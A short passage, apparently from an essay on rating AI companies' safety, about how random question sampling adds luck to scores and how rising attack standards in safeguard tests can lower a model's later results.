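The random part has to be fairly large. Suppose the pool has 200 yes-or-no questions and a company satisfies half of them. With 30 questions drawn each year, its score would typically differ from 50% by about 8 percentage points through luck. With 100 questions, it would typically differ by about 3.5 points. Asking every company the same questions in a given year would remove some of this luck from the ranking.

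Direct tests are harder to keep fixed because attackers keep finding new methods. FAR.AI plans to raise its standard as attacks improve, so a model could do worse in a later edition even if its safeguards were as strong as before. A rater could run both the old and new tests for one edition to show readers how much of the drop came from the harder tests.
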